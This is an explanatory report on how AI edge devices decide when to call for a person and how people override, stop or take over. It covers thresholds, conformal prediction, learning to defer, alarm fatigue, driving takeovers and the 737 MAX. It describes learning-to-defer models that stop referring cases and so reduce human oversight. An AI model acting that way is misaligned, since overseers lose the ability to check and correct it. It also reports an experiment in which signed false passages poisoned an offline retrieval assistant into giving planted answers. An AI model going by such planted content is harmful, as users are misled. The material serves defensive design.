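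The reasons a device gives for a result are more useful as claims about the case, which the user can check, than as an account of how the model reached the result. If the device's text describes a dark spot in the upper left of an image and a nurse sees none there, she has good grounds to reject the result. If she does see the spot, she has confirmed one observation, but the result may still be wrong and may rest on something the text didn't mention. A manufacturer can make these checks quicker by linking each claim to the part of the image, sensor reading or stored passage it refers to.

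## How the device decides to call for a person

For people who check a device only occasionally, its calls for help largely determine which cases they ever look at.

### From a score to a call

The device first scores the case. The score may be the model's confidence or another measure, such as how sharp an image is or how closely a question matches the stored documents. Software then compares the score with a threshold someone set in advance. If the score reaches the threshold, the device answers. If not, it can abstain, which means withholding an answer it rates as too unreliable, or escalate the case to a person.

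A device can abstain from judging a case without escalating it to a person, or do the reverse. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in companies, points out that "indeterminate" may be the correct final answer to a task, whereas escalation sends a finished result to a person for review. A screening device that shows "image too poor to judge" has abstained, but it has called for a person only if the case reaches someone who will deal with it. Until that person responds, the device applies its safe default.

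A threshold's effect can be described by its coverage, the share of cases the device answers itself, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Suppose the 100 lowest-confidence results from the clinic's device contain 25 of its 40 monthly errors, a slightly sharper separation than in the earlier example. If the device escalates those 100, its coverage is 90 per cent. The other 900 results contain 15 errors, so the selective risk is about 1.7 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if it answered everything.

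Raising the threshold never increases coverage. It usually lowers selective risk, but Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that this is not guaranteed. If a smear on the lens makes the device very confident in wrong results, a stricter threshold removes correct results and keeps those errors. A manufacturer therefore has to measure the risk at each level of coverage.

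The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen case from the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the score ranks every pair correctly. In the clinic, the split into 900 and 100 results separates correct results from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.77.

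### When a call is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the device's result is wrong and L the cost of a wrong result. Answering at once has an expected cost of p × L. If review costs c, the delay costs d, and the reviewer is always right, the device should escalate when

p × L > c + d

Dividing by L gives a threshold of (c + d) / L, and the device should escalate when p is greater than this. If a wrong result costs £200 and review and delay cost £10 each, the device should escalate every case with more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

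Lonkar's version of the rule also accounts for reviewers' mistakes. If a share r of escalated cases is still wrong after review, escalation costs c + d + r × L, and the threshold for p rises by r. Suppose the specialist catches 60 per cent of the device's errors and overrides 3 per cent of its correct results, the rates assumed earlier for the nurse. The 100 escalated cases have an average error rate of 25 per cent, so ten errors remain after review and about two new ones appear. That makes r about 12 per cent and raises the threshold to about 22 per cent, so calling for the specialist is only just worthwhile on average. If review and delay cost £30 in total instead of £20, escalation would cost more than it saved on average.

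Escalation still uses the specialist's effort much better than checking everything. At these rates, the clinic ends up with about 27 wrong results a month, compared with 45 when the nurse reviewed all 1,000. The reviewer could override up to 20 per cent of the correct results among escalated cases before doing more harm than good. The limit was 2.5 per cent when all cases were reviewed.

Reviewing 100 cases a month at five minutes each takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. If the specialist has only four hours, the device can escalate about 48 cases. Lonkar therefore adds a limit on review capacity to the rule, along with limits on the rate of critical errors. If no threshold satisfies all the limits, the system should not run without a person checking its output. Relaxing the limits after seeing the test results would defeat their purpose.

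A case sent for review also delays the cases behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate how a system should respond when experts have a queue. They weigh the benefit of a call against the review itself, the wait for it, and the extra waiting it causes for later cases. As a backlog grows, each call causes more waiting, so a case has to be more doubtful to justify one. In their tests with language models answering questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could review each question before the next arrived, but became essential when they fell behind. They assume that experts always answer correctly, so their model probably overstates the value of a call.

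### Waiting and the safe default

In the clinic, how long a case waits for review depends mainly on when it arises between monthly syncs. If cases are spread evenly, the average wait is half a month, and about 50 cases are open at any time. Waits range from one day for a case from the day before a sync to almost a month for one from the day after.

If harm grows with waiting, the cost rule has an odd consequence, because d is large just after a sync and small just before the next one. The device would answer doubtful cases itself early in the month and escalate equally doubtful ones later, and patients would reasonably object. The calculation is better treated as a reason to provide a faster route for urgent cases, such as having the nurse telephone a hospital.

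When a case has to wait for the specialist, the outcome depends largely on the safe default, which is what the nurse does in the meantime. If she acts on the device's provisional result, all 25 errors among the 100 escalated cases go uncorrected for an average of two weeks. If she refers all 100 patients to a hospital at once, nobody waits for the specialist, but the hospital sees many people who did not need to come and the specialist's later review adds little. Repeating the image takes a few minutes and may resolve the cases in which the first image was poor. A sensible default could be to take a second image for everyone and refer those whose second image is also doubtful.

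Devices that control physical equipment need a default that runs without the AI. Rüb and Gerhards propose a hard-coded layer that checks every action before the device carries it out, so that no model can overheat a boiler or move a robot arm outside its safe limits. For devices that depend on a cloud model, they describe a fallback mode that follows fixed rules when the connection fails. They do not test either measure. Choosing the fixed rules requires knowledge of the process, because stopping a conveyor is usually safe but stopping a cooling pump may damage the equipment it cools.

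The default also has to match the time available. A driver may have only seconds to respond to a call, and a pump wearer may sleep through one. If a person might not answer before harm occurs, the device's designers have to judge the default as though it were the final decision.

### Conformal prediction

The cost rule needs a trustworthy value of p. In conformal prediction, the device instead gives a set of possible answers, and the method fixes how often the set contains the right one. Statisticians call this rate "coverage", but that term also refers to the share of cases answered, so "capture rate" is clearer.

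For the clinic, the manufacturer could take 499 patients with known diagnoses whom the model has not trained on. For each patient, it records 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a high number means the model was badly wrong. It sorts the numbers from lowest to highest and, for a target of 99 per cent, takes the 495th, because 99 per cent of 500 (499 + 1) is 495. If that number is 0.9, the device includes in its set every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.1. If the model gives a patient 97 per cent for negative and 3 per cent for positive, the set contains only "negative", and the device answers. With probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, the set contains both answers, and the device calls for a person.

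The target has to be higher than the model's accuracy. The clinic's device is right 96 per cent of the time, so a target of 90 per cent would produce no sets with two answers. Some sets would instead be empty, and the device would have to treat those as doubtful.

The method works with any model and adds almost no computing on the device. Its guarantee requires new patients to be exchangeable with the calibration patients, which roughly means that both groups are drawn from the same population in the same way. The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) stresses that the average rate, the rate within a group of patients and the rate within one hospital are separate targets. If 5 per cent of the clinic's patients are over 80, a capture rate of 85 per cent for them and 99.7 per cent for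 everyone else still averages about 99 per cent.

Local drift removes the guarantee, and the capture rate can fall far below its target. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, with a target capture rate of 90 per cent. On other patients from the same records, the models achieved between 80 and 98 per cent. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, they achieved between 21 and 25 per cent. One model gave a single answer for every Boston patient and was wrong about 76 per cent of them. With this model, a device that calls for a person only when the set contains two answers would have made no calls.

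Eniolade designed this as a stress test, and it was severe. Seven of the 24 measurements were missing in Boston, so typical values from the Indian records replaced them, and the disease was much rarer in Boston. Most moves between clinics would be milder. But the failure also occurs when a population changes over time. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), capture rates ranged from 84 to 99.9 per cent in validation and from 12 to 100 per cent in later tests affected by COVID-19. Standard drift tests detected a change in every task, but could not distinguish the tasks where conformal prediction failed badly from those where it still worked.

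*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) proposes collecting a new calibration set for each place where the model runs. If only the mix of diagnoses differs and the clinic knows the local mix, the manufacturer can reweight the old set. Either way, the device needs local information, and confirmed diagnoses may take months to reach an offline clinic. Conformal prediction also has no way to handle an absent reviewer. It sorts the cases, and its guarantee holds even if nobody reviews the doubtful ones.

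### Learning to defer

A threshold on the device's confidence doesn't account for whether the reviewer would do any better. In learning to defer, developers train the model to take the reviewer's strengths into account. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the model has one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer". Each training case includes the true answer and the expert's answer, and training strengthens the "defer" output when the expert was right. The trained model defers to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

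Suppose the clinic's device has 70 per cent confidence in each of two results, and the specialist is right about 90 per cent of cases like the first and 60 per cent of cases like the second. The device should escalate the first and answer the second itself, but a confidence threshold would make it escalate both or neither.

The standard method assumes that the expert's accuracy stays the same, but people get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women correctly identified as healthy fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. They then ran a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over each working day. In separating patients with a finding from those without it, the radiologist and model together reached an average AUROC of 0.792 under the standard method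 and 0.837 under a version that accounted for the time of day.

The researchers exaggerated the simulated drift to make differences between the methods visible, so the size of that gain is a poor guide to what would happen in a real hospital. In a more realistic test, they replayed the answers of three real people labelling photographs. Accounting for drift raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the smallest gain may be due to chance. The clinic's specialist, who would need over eight hours for the escalated cases, could easily drift in this way.

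A more basic problem is that the reviewer may be absent. The standard calculation compares the model's answer with the expert's as though both were available immediately. In the clinic, deferring means two weeks under the safe default before a decision. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests methods on experts whose availability and skill change, but a device can learn from an expert only when it can reach one and receive the outcome.

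Learning to defer can also conflict with oversight. It aims to maximize the combined accuracy of the model and the reviewer, so a model with a low estimate of the reviewer's accuracy will stop referring cases, even if its own accuracy has since fallen. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce human oversight, and that a system which seldom defers cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered. They suggest occasional extra referrals to gather feedback.

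Sometimes the device needs a person to supply one fact rather than make the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that learning to defer can waste information when the model and the person each have information the other lacks. If the model has the vital signs and only a person can take the medical history, handing over the case leaves the vital signs unused. Asking the person for the history and adding it to the model's input can give a better result. This is attractive for an edge device because the nurse can answer a question about the patient immediately, while the specialist is weeks away.

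### An offline assistant on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured several of these mechanisms on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, with no network connection. It ran an assistant that answers questions from 950 stored passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. For each question, the software finds the three most similar passages and gives them to a language model, which must answer from them or label the question unanswerable. They compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

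The assistant received 300 questions. A hundred had an answer in the store, a hundred came from seven articles left out of the store, and a hundred were about topics in the store but asked for something the relevant passage did not contain. The assistant should have answered only the first hundred.

The first mechanism was a gate that withholds an answer when even the best passage is not similar enough to the question. The researchers set its threshold by conformal calibration to let through at least 90 per cent of answerable questions. The gate separated answerable questions from those about missing articles with an AUROC of 0.97, but from unanswerable questions on familiar topics with an AUROC of only 0.68. In tests on questions not used to set the threshold, it blocked 88 per cent of those about missing articles and 28 per cent of the unanswerable ones on familiar topics. Similarity shows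 whether the store covers a topic, but not whether it contains the answer. A plant engineer who asks for a pressure limit that the manual omits will still get a close match from the chapter on pressure.

The models' own judgement had the same weakness. They declined at least 91 per cent of questions about missing articles, but on familiar topics the smallest model declined 47 per cent of unanswerable questions, the middle one 66 per cent and the largest 71 per cent.

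The second mechanism was a simple output check. The smallest model often produced a citation marker with no answer after it, and the check turned such outputs into abstentions. The table shows how selective risk changed with each added mechanism.

| Model | Correct answers to 100 answerable questions | Risk, model's own abstention only | Risk with output check | Risk with output check and gate | Median time per question |
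|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 27 | 81% | 46% | 43% | 10 s |
| 3 billion | 75 | 39% | 38% | 37% | 22 s |
| 7 billion | 75 | 36% | 29% | 24% | 50 s |

The fall from 81 to 46 per cent overstates the improvement, because the check removed only empty answers. Over all 300 questions, the smallest model gave 27 correct answers, 23 wrong ones and 90 empty ones, and abstained on the rest. Before the check, 113 of its 140 responses counted as failures. Afterwards, 23 of 50 did, all of them the original wrong answers. The check is still worth having because it adds almost no overhead, lost no correct answers and gives the user a clear abstention instead of a blank.

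The gate reduced wrong answers, but for the largest model it also removed 7 of the 75 correct answers and raised the share of familiar-topic questions declined from 77 to 84 per cent. A further check, in which a second small model judged whether the passages supported the answer, barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When the middle model received five passages instead of three, its correct answers fell from 75 to 52, partly because it declined more questions that it could have answered.

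The researchers then tested how new documents reach an offline device. A publisher bundles the documents and adds a digital signature, which shows who issued them and that nobody has altered them since. Verifying a bundle took about 4.5 milliseconds. Checking only the signature and file integrity let through six of nine attacks, including expired bundles and bundles signed with a withdrawn key. Adding checks on version, expiry, key status and compatibility stopped all nine.

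None of these checks could stop false content from an authorised publisher. The researchers picked 30 questions that the middle model had answered correctly, wrote five false passages for each, and signed the new bundle with the genuine key. Correct answers fell from 30 to none. The assistant gave the planted answer 14 times, abstained 15 times and gave another answer once. The gate did not help because the false passages repeated the questions and so matched them unusually well, with an average similarity of 0.80 against a threshold of 0.50. Thirteen of the 14 planted answers passed every check.

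The experiment used one device, one family of models and one set of encyclopaedia questions, so its percentages will not apply to a maintenance manual or a clinical guideline. The failures have a more general cause, because each check tested the form, similarity, support or origin of the text and none tested whether it was true.

### Errors that never trigger a call

The planted answers are an extreme case of confident error. In the clinic, 15 of the 40 monthly errors have high confidence, so the device never escalates them to a specialist. Calling for a person more often would catch some of them, but each additional error would take more of the specialist's time to find. If the next 100 least certain results contained six errors, the specialist would need another eight hours to review them, and 94 of the results would be correct.

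A confidence score calculated by the model is often wrong for the same reason as the model's answer. If the model misclassifies a reflection as a lesion, the reflection raises both the probability of disease and the confidence score. Checks that do not depend on the model can help. A blur detector works without any information about the disease, and a second thermometer can give a different reading from the first even when the controller's confidence is high.

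Escalation also produces misleading feedback because, as Saketos and colleagues explain, the system learns the true answer only for cases it passes on. If early results make a confidence level look more reliable than it is, the system stops escalating those cases and never receives the evidence that would correct it. Their algorithm counters this by assuming the lowest reliability the evidence allows, so it calls for a person more often at first and less often as reviews accumulate. On a device that receives reviews once a month, this cautious period could be long. A clinic can also have someone check a sample of the cases the system never escalated.

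### Escalating on stakes

The cost rule multiplies the probability of an error by the harm it would do, but a confidence threshold uses only the probability. The threshold works if all errors are about equally harmful. Otherwise, the device calls for a person over likely but trivial errors and fails to call when there is a small chance of serious harm. The table compares three rules, assuming that a call costs £10 in total and that the reviewer is always right.

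| Chance of error | Cost of error | Expected loss | Uncertainty rule: call above 10% | Stakes rule: call above £500 | Cost rule: call above £10 expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £20 | £4 | Call | Answer | Answer |
| 20% | £1,000 | £200 | Call | Call | Call |
| 2% | £1,000 | £20 | Answer | Call | Call |
| 0.1% | £1,000 | £1 | Answer | Call | Answer |

If the estimates are right, the cost rule makes the best use of the reviewer. But if the device is overconfident and the true chance of error in the last row is 10 per cent, the expected loss is £100, and only the stakes rule calls for a person. A stakes rule does not use the model's confidence score, so drift in that score can't prevent the call.

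Lonkar combines such rules with confidence in a framework for software that reads financial documents. In an invented example, the software reads a bank statement almost perfectly but gets one sign wrong, so a payroll payment of 480,000 appears as money received. A separate check finds that the balance no longer adds up, sends the record to a person and blocks the payment until that person has settled it. The framework also sets an error limit for each critical item, such as an amount or an account number, and good average accuracy cannot make up for exceeding a limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a critical error occurs less than once in 1,000 cases, a manufacturer would need about 2,995 independent test cases without an error. The paper is entirely theoretical, so it is unknown how well the combination works in practice.

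A stakes rule might require a pump's wearer to confirm any dose above a certain size, or make a controller wait for an engineer before restarting a motor after an emergency stop. The Canadian guidance's advice to decide in advance which actions need human approval is one such rule. Most calls under a stakes rule concern correct outputs, so wrongly overriding even a few of them can cancel out the benefit of the errors caught. The rule therefore suits a few actions that a person can verify independently, and is a poor choice for a long list of cases where the person can only guess.

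### Alarm fatigue

None of the rules so far accounts for reviewers becoming less responsive as calls accumulate. This problem, known as alarm fatigue, is best studied in hospital staff. Too many alarms, especially ones that need no action, lead people to respond late, turn the volume down or switch the alarm off.

Reported alarm figures from intensive care are high but vary widely. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 device alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a paper on an alarm-fatigue questionnaire, cites 100 to 400 per bed. It also cites an estimate that staff spend nearly a third of their working time on false alarms. A review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reports that 72 to 99 per cent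 of alarms needed no action in earlier studies, and up to 94 per cent in newer syntheses. Hospitals set their monitors differently and researchers use different definitions of an alarm that needs action, so none of these numbers is a reliable forecast for another device.

*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024 and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This doesn't support the idea that working fewer days, and so meeting fewer alarms, protects people from fatigue, though the sample is too small to show that the two groups are equally fatigued.

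The clinic's device calls for a person about five times per working day, far less often than an intensive-care monitor does, but 75 of every 100 calls concern results that were correct. It is uncertain whether the low number of calls makes up for the high share that are unnecessary. Even one unnecessary alarm a night may be enough to make a pump wearer silence the alarm.

Fatigue changes the cost rule because the reviewer's error rate r rises with the number of calls. Each extra call makes the response to every other call a little worse, and the device's calculation omits this effect. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by grouping calls that can wait into one list and using sound only for those that can't. It also has to base the limit on calls on the number people can answer carefully, which will usually be lower than the number they have time to open.

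## How a person overrides, stops or takes over

When a device alerts a person, or someone notices an error without an alert, what they can do depends on the controls they have. An override can range from ignoring one result to shutting the device down.

### Six acts of control

| Act | Who can do it | How fast | How long it lasts | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | On-site user; remote reviewer after a sync | Seconds on site | One case | Anything people or machines have already done because of the output |
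| Correct the output | Anyone with access who knows the right answer | Seconds to minutes on site; days or weeks remotely | One record, until someone changes it again | Harm that occurred before the correction |
| Change a setting | On-site user within limits; fleet owner beyond them | Minutes on site; next sync remotely | Every later case, until someone changes it back | Decisions made under the old setting |
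| Pause or stop the AI | On-site user; remote staff if the link works | Under a second with a hardwired switch; next sync remotely | Until a timer ends or someone restarts it | Movement under way, or a dose already given |
| Take manual control | A trained person at the device; rarely someone remote with a fast link | Seconds, or longer for a distracted person | As long as the person keeps it up | The speed, position or temperature the system leaves behind |
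| Return to an earlier model version | Fleet owner or manufacturer; a technician on site with a stored copy | Minutes if the device has a copy; weeks if it must wait for one | Until the next update | Results from the newer model |

Suppose a smear on the lens makes a clinic's screening device report disease in healthy patients. The nurse can reject each false positive, but the next image will have the same smear. Raising the threshold for a positive result will reduce the false alarms. However, once the lens is clean, the device will miss real disease until she changes the threshold back. Pausing the device while she cleans the lens solves the problem. Reverting to an earlier model version would probably not help, because the smear would still be on the lens.

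To return to an earlier version of the model, the device needs a stored copy and has to restore the matching thresholds and calibration curve with it. Any fault that the update fixed comes back. If fifty clinics use the model, those that are offline keep running the newer version until they next synchronise, so for several weeks the same patient might get different results at two clinics.

### The time available

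An override prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

The time until harm runs from the device's error to the point when nobody can prevent the damage. The time to act includes the time the equipment or the body takes to respond.

Suppose a pump gives too much insulin at night and the wearer's glucose will become dangerously low in 60 minutes. An alarm sounds after 20 minutes and wakes her, she takes 5 minutes to work out what is wrong, and the sugar she eats takes 15 minutes to act. The total is 40 minutes, so she is safe. If she sleeps through the alarm for another half hour, the total rises to 70 minutes and the sugar acts too late. Stopping the pump would not be enough by itself, because the insulin already under her skin keeps working for hours.

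A person who checks at fixed intervals, without an alarm, can take a whole interval to notice a problem. If a motor bearing fails four hours after the first warning signs, and the engineer needs 20 minutes to diagnose the fault and 10 to shut the motor down, the checks can be at most three and a half hours apart.

### Takeover times in driving research

Most measurements of takeover come from cars. In conditionally automated driving, the driver may watch a video until the car issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time between that request and the point where the system reaches the limit of its abilities. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long this budget should be. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking.

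Across 520 cases in an earlier analysis, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. In another source, the mean was 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, though company test drivers may react faster than ordinary drivers. Most people respond fairly quickly but a minority take much longer, so a time limit based on the mean is too short for some drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, links shorter times to urgent situations, empty hands and requests that the driver can hear or feel.

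A driver who touches the brake has only begun to take over. Researchers often test a time budget of 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers given that long still have a poor grasp of the situation. They took the time budgets recommended in ten studies, which ranged from 7 to 15 seconds, and subtracted the takeover times. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to begin the manoeuvre and had 6 seconds left to complete it. The 6-second figure partly reflects the design of the studies, since eight of the ten recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one.

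If the time budget is very long, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour an adaptive budget, which adds a buffer to the predicted takeover time. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes a version in which the buffer levels off as the predicted time grows. Both proposals depend on predicting how a particular driver will react, and on the car detecting its limit early enough to make the request.

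Sometimes the car issues no takeover request. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) examines silent failures, in which the car's perception of the road or its plan does not match the actual hazard. These failures can occur with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise throughout.

Researchers at Volvo Cars staged a similar situation on a test track, using an object that the car could not handle. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the results, and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses the drivers' reactions in more detail. Seventy-six people supervised a car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The researchers simulated highly reliable automation, with a safety driver in the back seat. Beforehand, they warned participants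 that the system had limits, such as objects in the lane, and told them to intervene when necessary.

The vehicle in front then swerved and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 3 seconds ahead. The participants' car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it, some without putting their hands on the wheel. Reminders had kept people's eyes on the road, and requiring some of them to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded.

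Almost all those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They had noticed the object but did not realise in time that they had to respond. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their ratings. A bag on a test track may also have seemed less threatening than a real obstacle. Even so, the result counts against relying on cameras that check only where a driver is looking.

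Danger can also keep growing after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and analysed the 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. It measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the gap was still closing when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. About a quarter of the conflicts were probably still unresolved after five seconds.

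These figures do not show that taking over made matters worse, since drivers tend to intervene when a gap is already closing. Time to collision can also fall while a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. If the gap is s and the closing speed is c, time to collision starts to rise only when the car slows relative to the one ahead by more than c²/s. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, that is 3.3 metres per second squared. Steady braking at 2 metres per second squared would still prevent the crash, using 25 of the 30 metres, but time to collision would keep falling at first. A designer who counts only the driver's reaction time will therefore allow too little time for a takeover, because the car also needs time to respond.

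### Stops that work without the AI

A stop control that works through the AI may fail when the AI does. If the processor that runs both the AI and the touch screen freezes, pressing "stop" on the screen has no effect. A language model that controls equipment may misread an instruction to stop, or continue with the next step of its plan. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends independent stops, which do not have these weaknesses.

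A hardwired emergency stop breaks the circuit that powers the motor, so it works whatever the software is doing. A watchdog timer works even when nobody is present. This separate circuit switches the equipment to its safe state if the main processor stops sending a regular signal. But a watchdog does not detect a controller that is running normally and giving wrong commands. For that, the device needs an independent limit, such as a thermal switch that cuts the heater at a fixed temperature. The switch needs its own sensor, because a faulty thermometer shared with the AI would make both fail.

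Cutting the power is a safe way to stop a saw or a conveyor, but it is dangerous for an insulin pump. Even the pump's usual fallback, a preset background dose, is sometimes wrong. The pump should suspend insulin for a limited time when the wearer's glucose is already low, but suspending it when glucose is high makes the problem worse. Stopping a car in the fast lane creates a new hazard. An aircraft cannot pause in the air, so switching off its automation leaves the pilots to fly it from whatever speed and attitude it has reached.

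Designers can provide several levels of stopping. One control might switch off the AI and leave a simple controller running on fixed rules, while another cuts power to the moving parts. The labels have to show what keeps running after each control is used, because a person in a hurry will assume that "stop" stops everything.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that an override can fail even when trained people are present and no network link is involved. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software, not AI. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Ethiopian Airlines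 flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

The trouble began with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft had two, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* explains that mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor on the Lion Air jet the day before the crash, and that an error in an earlier repair had left it 21 degrees out of alignment. The warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge.

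MCAS then pushed the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could counter each command with electric trim switches on the control column, but the software then reset and, because the sensor reading was still too high, pushed the nose down again. This happened more than twenty times on the Lion Air flight. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), lists the repeated commands as a safety issue separate from the reliance on one sensor.

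Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS, so the pilots had no way of knowing what they were fighting. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing at first defended the design by saying pilots could disable MCAS with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves when nobody has commanded it. That procedure required them to recognise the runaway, control the nose with the column and trim switches, and disconnect the autopilot. If the movement continued, they had to flip two switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, then adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

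A typical stabilizer runaway is continuous, but MCAS stopped when the pilots countered it and started again a few seconds later. The bad sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so MCAS was only one of several apparent faults. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, made the same criticism more generally in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman said the crews had faced many alarms at once and had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed.

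Some evidence supports Boeing's position. The evening before the crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same Lion Air aircraft, used the cut-out switches and landed safely. But a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit and had attention to spare.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to put the runaway procedure for these conditions into their flight manuals. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew flipped the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was already flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the trim wheel. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The procedure required the crew to stop the automation and take manual control, and they could do only the first.

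MCAS was one of several causes of the first crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors. Boeing still changed the automation as well as the training. According to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, MCAS now ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and pushes the nose down only once per event. A pilot who rejects the command no longer has to keep rejecting it. An edge device that recalculates from the same bad sensor every few seconds needs similar protection, such as a rule that suspends the function after two rejections in a row until someone has checked the sensor.

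### Sending an override over an intermittent link

A remote command may arrive after the situation that justified it has changed. Suppose an engineer away from the plant wants to restart a water pump whose controller is often offline. A careful system would handle the command in five steps:

1. At 09:00 the engineer issues a signed command to run the pump at 60 per cent. It has a unique number and states what she assumed: the pump is off, the safety guard is closed, and the controller's change counter is at 418. The counter goes up by one whenever anyone alters the machine.
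2. The command expires at 09:30. If the controller reconnects later than that, it discards the command.
3. The controller reconnects at 09:20 and compares its state with the engineer's assumptions. If a mechanic opened the guard at 09:10, the counter is at 419, so the controller leaves the pump off and reports why.
4. If nothing has changed, the controller starts the pump and stores the command's number. Should the link deliver a second copy, the controller recognises the number and ignores it.
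5. The controller confirms the result by sending the measured speed. Until that message arrives, the engineer's screen should show the outcome as unknown.

The expiry time prevents a forgotten command from starting the pump days later, and the unique number prevents a repeated instruction to lower the speed by 10 per cent from lowering it twice. The expiry check needs a reasonably accurate clock, which devices that spend months offline may not have. A cheap clock that drifts two seconds a day is a minute out after a month. That is too little to matter for a half-hour limit, but a clock that resets whenever the battery runs flat could make the check unreliable.

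A late stop is usually better than none, so a conveyor's controller could accept a stop command whatever its counter shows. But a command to suspend insulin, sent at two in the morning when the wearer's glucose was low, could do harm if it reached the pump at seven, when her glucose was high. The pump has to check the current glucose reading before it obeys.

Because the clinic's device syncs monthly, a correction may reach it long after the patient has gone home. Suppose the specialist finds that a negative result from 12 days ago should have been positive. They correct the record, the device receives the change and the software confirms it, but the patient is still at home and believes she is healthy. Someone has to telephone her and separately confirm that she has been reached and has an appointment. Alternatively, the nurse may have become suspicious a week earlier and sent her to hospital,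 so the system should show the specialist any later entries before the correction replaces them.

### Controls that people can use

Controls have to be within reach where people will need them, and they have to work with gloves, wet hands or poor eyesight if that is how people use the device. An emergency stop behind a locked panel satisfies a checklist but will not help a machine operator whose sleeve is caught. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that designers often assume overseers can intervene even when the interface is too slow or unclear for them to do so.

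People also need to see which mode the device is in. In a car, pressing the brake usually switches off the speed control, but pressing the accelerator may switch it off or override it only while the driver's foot is down, depending on the model. A driver who confuses the two may believe the car will brake when it won't. Someone using a pump could make the same mistake if it looks identical whether the AI or the preset programme is setting the dose. The display should show the mode continuously, and a sound or vibration should signal any change. It can also help to show what the machine intends to do next. *From Awareness to Intent* cites evidence that projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses when the system failed without warning.

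The device should show the person whether the override worked, not just that it registered the button press. If a nurse rejects a result, she needs to know whether it has already gone to the patient's record or triggered a letter.

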